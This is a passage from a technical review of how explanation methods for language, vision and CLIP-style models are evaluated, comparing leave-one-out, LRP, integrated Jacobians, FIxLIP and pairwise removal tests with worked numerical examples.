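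They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting an error in the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The split is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is poor guidance for an applicant looking for the error whose correction would lower the score most.

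The rival view is that the criteria all measure the same thing imperfectly and disagree because of error. Zheng and colleagues evaluate criteria on roughly that basis. They worsen an explanation method in steps by adding random errors, then check whether each criterion recovers the known order. Their own criterion does this better than earlier ones, while plain removal sometimes ranks completely random explanations above ones that match the ground truth. It is hard to attribute that ranking to a legitimate difference in purpose.

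So error explains some of the disagreement, but the criteria still give three different winners in the four-token example, where every score is exact. Adding random errors to an explanation should make it worse by any sensible criterion, so the test of Zheng and colleagues can be used to detect a broken criterion but not to choose between A, B and C.

The choice of replacement input is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that it could be part of the claim or the measurement. Picard and colleagues prove that this choice matters even for linear models. If zero replaces a removed feature, Gradient × Input gives the best possible deletion score. If the experimenter adds uniform noise to the feature instead, plain gradients give the best score. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ with inputs 1 and 4, zeroing each input in turn changes the output by 3 and 4, so x₂ matters more. Adding 0.5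 to each in turn changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so x₁ matters more. Both answers are correct, because zeroing measures what a feature contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. Picard and colleagues instead present the disagreement as instability in the test.

The effect also appears in large models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores internal parts of language models, tried disabling those parts by replacing their values either with values from another input or with zeros. Some gradient methods did well with values from another input but much worse with zeros.

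### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

You et al. directly tested whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicts the effect of removing a token. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For each text, they hid one token at a time from attention, recorded the change in the output, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with the LRP scores.

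They compared two versions of LRP. CP-LRP follows the rules of Ali and colleagues, which hold the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP, the newer version, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the content that attention transfers. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to one.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
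|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The removal gap is computed from perturbation curves. It is the model's average output when the least relevant tokens are removed first, minus its average output when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

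You et al. identify two causes of the low correlations. The first is the equal split at multiplications, which also produces the two answers for 2 × 3 × 4. They tested two small attention networks that differ only in the order of the multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore give the same explanation for networks that compute the same function and still fail to predict the effect of removing tokens.

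The other cause is the softmax, which gives every token some weight even when none stands out. AttnLRP can treat this default weight as evidence. The rule also relies on a linear approximation around the current attention scores, but removing a token is a large change. Holding the weights fixed in a single layer improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers. But this comparison doesn't fully isolate the softmax, because fixing the weights also removes the equal split between weights and content.

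The implications for BiLRP are mixed. Vasileiou and Eberle used the rules of Ali and colleagues, the version that agrees better with leave-one-out. Those rules don't split relevance between weights and content, so the problem with the equal split doesn't directly apply. But even 0.52 is a modest correlation, and 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in removal effects. These correlations were also measured on classifiers, not similarity models. Because summing the rows of a BiLRP table gives essentially ordinary LRP scores for the similarity, those sums may have the same weakness. They shouldn't be read as predictions of the effect of deleting a word unless that has been checked. Integrated Jacobians call for at least as much caution, because the results for integrated gradients, their single-text relative, were near zero.

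### Whether leave-one-out should be the standard

Leave-one-out is a good yardstick because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, and each score has a plain meaning, the effect of deleting one token. It is also practical for sentence similarity. A 20-token sentence takes 21 runs of the encoder, while BiLRP takes 768 backward passes per sentence. You et al. call leave-one-out computationally prohibitive because it needs a separate run for every token, but that objection hardly applies here.

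Their results also show why leave-one-out makes a poor general standard. Both versions of LRP have a larger removal gap than leave-one-out, and on the full reviews the gap is more than twice as large. If leave-one-out scores were the true importance of each token, departing from them should have made the perturbation curves worse. Redundancy is a likely reason. A long review expresses its opinion several times, so removing one word has little effect, and the scores are little help in choosing which words to remove together. You and colleagues also acknowledge that masking may push the inputs off-distribution.

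Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found erasure, their form of leave-one-out, to be good but not the best. They masked the tokens each method chose until the answer changed or they reached their limit of 50%. On the short film-review sentences, with the fine-tuned Gemma and one of the editors, they masked an average of 35.5% of tokens with erasure, 33.5% with a simple gradient measure and 44.6% with random choice.

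A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore good evidence against using an explanation to predict the effects of single deletions, but weak evidence that the explanation divides up the score wrongly. For the French sentence, leave-one-out correctly predicts that removing any one word won't change the answer, but an explanation that spreads the credit over all the words can be just as correct about which words led to that answer.

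## Perturbation tests for pairs of tokens

Each cell in a pair table refers to two tokens, one from each text. The removal tests described so far mostly rank single tokens, using sum-pooling if necessary, and leave the individual cells untested. Testing a cell directly requires removing each of its tokens alone and both together.

### One token from each text

Let y(x, x′) be the similarity of two texts. Write x∖i for the first text without its token i, and x′∖j for the second text without its token j. With all other tokens left in place, the four-way difference for the pair is

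$$D_{ij} = y(x,x') - y(x_{\setminus i},x') - y(x,x'_{\setminus j}) + y(x_{\setminus i},x'_{\setminus j})$$

This is the score with both tokens, minus the two scores with only one of them, plus the score with neither. If each token shifts the score by a fixed amount whether or not the other is there, the four terms cancel out. Otherwise, the result is the part of the score that depends on having both, such as the 5 points for "cheap" and "budget" in the first example.

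The test takes little computation on a Siamese encoder. The similarity is a dot product of two separate embeddings, so the difference factorises:

$$D_{ij} = \big\langle \phi(x) - \phi(x_{\setminus i}),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x'_{\setminus j}) \big\rangle$$

The experimenter encodes each text once in full and once with each token removed in turn. For texts of ten and twelve tokens, this takes 24 encoder runs and gives all 120 differences. The formula also works for the cosine if φ is the embedding scaled to length one.

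In a model that adds up one fixed vector per token, deleting token i changes the embedding by exactly that token's vector, u_i. Deleting token j from the second text changes the other embedding by v_j. The difference is then

$$D_{ij} = \langle u_i, v_j \rangle$$

which is the cell in the table of dot products. For such a model, any correct table has to agree with the removal test.

The result still depends on the choice of replacement. Using the same mask token, with vector r, in both places gives ⟨u_i − r, v_j − r⟩, which includes the match between the two masks. Ordinary words can cause the same problem. The two guitar sentences share two nouns, so a perfect noun counter outputs 2. Changing "guitar" to "violin" in either sentence lowers the count to 1, but changing it in both creates a new match and brings the count back to 2. The four-way difference is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, twice the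 true value. Using "violin" in one sentence and "drum" in the other gives the correct value, 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

### Why a cell and a removal effect can differ

In a Transformer, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the words around it, so the change in the embedding no longer equals that word's own vector. Two small encoders that each turn a text into a single number illustrate the effect. The first outputs 1 only if the text contains both "hot" and "dog", and the second outputs 1 if the text contains at least one of "coffee" and "espresso". In both cases, the other text is a single word with an embedding of 1, so the similarity is 1.

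| Pair | Integrated Jacobians | Four-way difference, other word present | Four-way difference, other word absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot–sausage | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee–latte | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With an empty text as the reference, integrated Jacobians split the score equally between the two words in both cases, while the four-way difference depends on whether the other word is present. All of these numbers are valid, because the integrated Jacobians divide up the score and the differences measure how much of it depends on the pair in a particular context.

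When a backpropagated cell doesn't match D_ij, the method may therefore still have calculated the cell correctly, but a reader shouldn't use it to predict the effect of removing both words. The last two columns also differ from each other, so a removal test of pairs has to specify what else is in the text.

### Averaging over contexts with FIxLIP

One way to avoid choosing a single context is to average over many. Baniecki and colleagues do this in FIxLIP, their method for models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits a picture. The tokens are the words or word pieces of the caption and the square patches of the picture. For a mask M, meaning the set of tokens left visible, FIxLIP predicts the similarity as

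$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

These are the constant, single-token and pair terms described earlier. A pair can be two caption tokens, two picture tokens or one of each. FIxLIP fits the terms to the model's actual similarity ν(M) by minimizing the average squared error over many random masks.

The mask weight p is the probability that each token stays visible. With 60 tokens and p = 0.7, a mask keeps 42 tokens on average. Setting p = 0.5 gives every mask the same weight, while higher values give more weight to nearly complete inputs, which are less likely to be off-distribution. The pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are four-way differences averaged over random masks of the other tokens, drawn using p.

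In the small example, the hot–sausage term is p, because the pair matters only when "dog" is visible, and the coffee–latte term is 1 − p. At p = 0.5 both are 0.5, the same as the integrated Jacobians. At p = 0.7 they are 0.7 and 0.3. FIxLIP also gives "hot" and "dog" a pair term of 0.7 with each other, which a table of only cross-text pairs would omit. The full explanation, including the constant and single-token terms, adds up to 0.97 instead of 1, because FIxLIP trades exact conservation for a better fit to the masked inputs.

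Fitting so many terms takes a lot of data, but separate encoders help here too, because each encoding can be reused. Encoding a thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions takes 2,000 encoder runs, and pairing every picture with every caption gives a million similarity scores. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores per explanation. Reusing encodings cut one model's running time by a factor of more than 20.

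### Three measures for pair explanations

Across 1,000 random masks, their first measure computes the rank correlation between the explanation's predicted similarity and the model's actual similarity. It uses ranks because gradient methods do not produce scores on the same scale as the similarity.

The second measure is the area between insertion and deletion curves (AID). For every size k, the experimenter finds the k tokens that the explanation predicts will give the highest similarity and the k tokens that it predicts will give the lowest, then runs the model on both sets:

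$$\text{AID} = \sum_{k} \big[\nu(M_{\max,k}) - \nu(M_{\min,k})\big]$$

A larger area means a better explanation, and random explanations have an average area of zero. Real inputs have too many possible sets of tokens to try them all, so Baniecki and colleagues use a greedy search that adds one token at a time.

Because this measure chooses sets by their pair terms, it can detect wrong pairings that sum-pooling hides. In the "cheap flights" model, the best two tokens under the correct table are "cheap" and "budget", which score 5 on their own. The crosswise table has the same row and column sums, but its best two are "cheap" and "airfare", which score only 1. Over all set sizes, the correct table gets an area of 7 and the crosswise table gets at most 3.

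The third measure is the pointing game with four photographs in one picture, described earlier. Baniecki and colleagues built ten such games from ten categories, including goldfish, tractors and pizza, with 50 pictures for each. A cell has the right sign if it is positive for a patch of the word's own photograph or negative for any other patch. The random score of 0.25 given there is what a table with the same positive value in every cell would get. By their formula, a table with random signs would score about 0.5, so 0.5 is the safer baseline for methods that produce negative cells.

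### Right matches, poor curves

The measures give conflicting results for XCLIP. This is Baniecki and colleagues' name for Moeller and colleagues' method, which applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP. The pointing-game scores below are for the smaller of two CLIP models.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
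| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

XCLIP trails with one object but leads when there are several words to match. It also leads on the larger model, scoring 0.87 for four objects against 0.77 to 0.81 for the versions of FIxLIP. But on the smaller model's insertion and deletion curves, computed on 1,000 captioned photographs, XCLIP does poorly while FIxLIP does well.

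Baniecki and colleagues suspect that XCLIP fails on the curves because it has terms only for cross-modal pairs, each made of one caption token and one image patch. It has no terms for single tokens or for pairs within the caption or the picture, and this alone could explain the failure. For example, a picture might have a dog patch and a grass patch, with the caption "dog". A patch can also have some similarity to a blank caption, which gives it a term of its own that XCLIP leaves out.

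| Patch | Cell with "dog" | Own term | Score with "dog" if only this patch is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Grass | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The cells have the right signs, so a table of them gets a perfect score in the pointing game. But the table implies that the dog patch is the better one to keep, while the model gives the grass patch a higher score. The cells are correct and add up to 2, the four-way difference for the whole picture and the whole caption. The other 3 points of the full score come from the patches' own terms, which the table leaves out.

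Integrated Jacobians always add up to this whole-input difference, which Moeller and colleagues treat as approximately the similarity score. If a black image or an empty caption has a nonzero similarity score, the table can still describe the cross-modal part well but predict the full score poorly.

This explanation of XCLIP's curves is plausible but untested. An easy check would be to delete the single-token and within-modality terms from a fitted FIxLIP explanation and redraw its curves. If the curves fell to XCLIP's level, the missing terms would be enough to explain the failure. If they stayed well above that level, XCLIP's cells would be part of the cause.

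### The same method under a friendlier protocol

XCLIP's own paper contains perturbation tests that favour the method. Moeller and colleagues removed or inserted the top-ranked tokens in one input while keeping the other intact, and measured the area under the similarity curve. They compared XCLIP with several other pair methods, including InteractionLIME, which also fits its cells to the model's responses to random masks. The results below are for OpenAI's original CLIP model.

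| Test | XCLIP | InteractionLIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove image patches (low is good) | 16.33 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
| Insert image patches (high is good) | 24.43 | 20.58 | 20.47 |
| Remove caption tokens (low is good) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Insert caption tokens (high is good) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

These results are consistent with the poor curves because the two protocols test different things. When the caption is intact, each patch is ranked by a single score, the sum of its cells over the caption. The test doesn't compare patch scores with word scores, and it can't detect errors in how the cells pair patches with words if the sums are right.

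Keeping one input whole also makes the missing terms matter less. Suppose the caption in the dog example had four words, each with the same cells as "dog". With the whole caption visible, keeping only the dog patch would score 4 × 3 − 1 = 11 and keeping only the grass patch would score 4 × (−1) + 4 = 0, so the table would rank the patches correctly. With three of the four words masked, the scores would be 2 and 3 again, and the table's ranking would be wrong. Baniecki and colleagues mask both inputs together, so their curves contain many cases like the second.

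The protocols differ in other ways. Moeller and colleagues used the larger CLIP model. XCLIP's code ran out of memory on that model for captions of more than 24 tokens, so Baniecki and colleagues could draw its curves only for the smaller model. They replaced patches with zeros after normalisation, which is roughly an average colour, while XCLIP measures its shares relative to a black image. XCLIP also explains a late hidden layer, where the vector at a patch's position already contains information from other patches, whereas masking changes the input. The methods that XCLIP beat in its own paper did not include FIxLIP or any other method with single-token terms.

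Moeller and colleagues also tried a more natural perturbation, replacing one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. They compared the cells linking that word to the object's region of the picture before and after the replacement. In 100 hand-made examples, the similarity between caption and picture fell in 95.2% of cases, and the values in those cells also fell in 95.2%. In 500 generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%.

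This avoids half-masked captions, and the cells mostly change in the expected direction. But the percentages don't show whether the cells and the similarity fell in the same examples. Examples where the wrong object didn't lower the similarity are the informative ones, because the cells of a faithful table shouldn't fall there either. Adding a second picture that contains neither object would give the four scores needed for a four-way difference, all from natural inputs.

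### Tests that match the fitting

FIxLIP has an advantage on two of the three measures. It fits its terms to predict the model's responses to random masks, and the correlation measure tests those predictions on new masks, often drawn with the same p. The curves use different sets of tokens but the same kind of masking. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation results confirm FIxLIP optimises faithfulness as they define it. The other methods, which have a different aim, reach correlations of about 0.5.

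Fitting and testing on the same kind of data is legitimate if prediction is the goal, and a method that predicts how CLIP responds to masked inputs captures something real about CLIP. But the results don't show that FIxLIP better explains how the score for the unmasked input arises.

The results depend closely on the p used for fitting. Explanations fitted with p = 0.7 do better on the curves when up to half of the input is missing, and those fitted with p = 0.3 do better when more than half is missing. However, the p = 0.7 version does much better on sparse masks than the p = 0.3 version does on dense ones. This is a practical reason to prefer a high p, which also gives more natural inputs.

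InteractionLIME shows that fitting to masks doesn't guarantee a good result. In tests by Moeller and colleagues, it nearly matched XCLIP on captions with the original CLIP model and did better on another CLIP model, scoring 4.05 against 4.32 for removing caption tokens (lower is better). On image patches it was barely better than random. They suspect it had too few samples for the image, and a rough count supports this, since ten caption tokens and 200 patches make 2,000 pairs, which they fitted to only 1,000 scores.

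The pointing game does not give FIxLIP this advantage, because FIxLIP never sees the planted matches. But it has the usual weakness of planted ground truth, since nobody trained CLIP to tell the four photographs apart and a faithful table could lose points wherever the model confuses them. Baniecki and colleagues also use the game to compare models. With one object named, FIxLIP scores 0.83 on CLIP and 0.90 on SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, and they conclude that SigLIP-2 "can be more faithfully explained". But the scores could just as well differ because SigLIP-2 is better at matching words to objects, even if both explanations are equally faithful.

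A fairer comparison of XCLIP and FIxLIP would test only the values that both provide, those for pairs of a caption token and a patch. The experimenter could measure the four-way difference for each pair, in several contexts that neither method was fitted to, and correlate it with each method's values. XCLIP would not be penalized for the terms it omits, because they cancel out of the difference wherever the score is a sum of single-token and pair terms.

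In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a medical model that splits "saddle embolus" into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Masking "dle" but not "sad" produces a meaningless caption, so they used a grammar parser to group tokens into phrases and masked whole phrases instead. On captions of fewer than ten words, their preferred grouping raised the average AID from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given spreads of 0.34 and 0.41.

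On captions of more than 30 words, separate tokens had a slightly higher AID, but the groups scored much better on a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the separate tokens do well because they reflect the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs. But if the model responds to those words, an explanation that includes them is more faithful, even if doctors find it harder to read.

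### Pairs of words and groups of pixels

Similar disagreements appear for models that read two texts together. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer spans. The models were BERT and BART classifiers that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Two datasets, two models and three underlying techniques gave 12 comparisons.

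Comprehensiveness was measured as how often masking the top-ranked items changed the prediction. Single tokens did best in seven of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in five. Token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did worse than random tokens. For sufficiency, where only the top-ranked items stay visible, span pairs did best in seven comparisons.

To compare the three types fairly, Sun and colleagues masked the same number of distinct tokens for each. They had to flatten the pairs into lists of tokens, so the test did not account for which tokens were paired. Their comparison with human annotations shows how much flattening can hide. In these existing annotations, people had marked the related words in the two texts. Sun and colleagues measured how well each method's ranking recovered the annotations, with 100 as a perfect score. These are the results for BERT on SNLI, a dataset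 of sentence pairs.

| Source of the token pairs | Agreement on pairs | Agreement on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 29.0 | 74.9 |
| Attention | 37.0 | 79.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.1 | 73.2 |
| Random | 23.4 | 75.0 |

The pairs from integrated gradients look worse than random ones when judged by tokens but clearly better when judged as pairs. They match people's pairings but do badly when Sun and colleagues mask their tokens, much as XCLIP finds the right objects but does badly on the curves. Shapley pairs show the reverse on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They are among the better pairs on comprehensiveness, but with BERT they score only 4.0 for agreement with human pairings, against 10.2 for random pairs. Agreement with human pairings measures plausibility, so neither result shows which pairs are more faithful.

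The Shapley pair scores in this study also measure something other than interaction. The method computes each token's importance when the other is present and averages the two values. If a model simply adds contributions of 2 and 6 from two tokens, the four-way difference is zero, but the study's formula gives the pair a score of 2. A token that matters a lot on its own therefore raises the scores of all its pairs. This may help those pairs in a removal test that flattens pairs into tokens, but it would count against them in a direct test.

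For image classifiers, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact and merges them into groups. It scores the groups with first derivatives averaged along a path, because second derivatives can vanish where the model's response is flat. Its removal test replaces the top-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. The table gives results for one network, VGG, and higher values are better.

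| Method | What it scores | Bird photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | Groups of pixels | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | Single pixels | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| MoXI | Groups of patches | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Archipelago | Groups of larger regions | 0.06 | 0.27 |

H-Sets comes first on both datasets, but modelling interactions does not otherwise help consistently. On the bird photographs, integrated gradients beat the other two group methods in the table, and beat Archipelago by a huge margin. On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, integrated gradients come last.

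Even H-Sets' lead may be due less to interactions than it seems. The method starts each group from the pixel that integrated gradients rank highest in a region. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead, the score on the bird photographs fell from 0.65 to 0.50, well below the score of integrated gradients alone. Changing how strongly two pixels had to interact to be grouped made little difference. When they raised this threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 on ImageNet with another network, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. The removal test was sensitive to where the groups were in the picture and hardly at all to which pixels counted as interacting.
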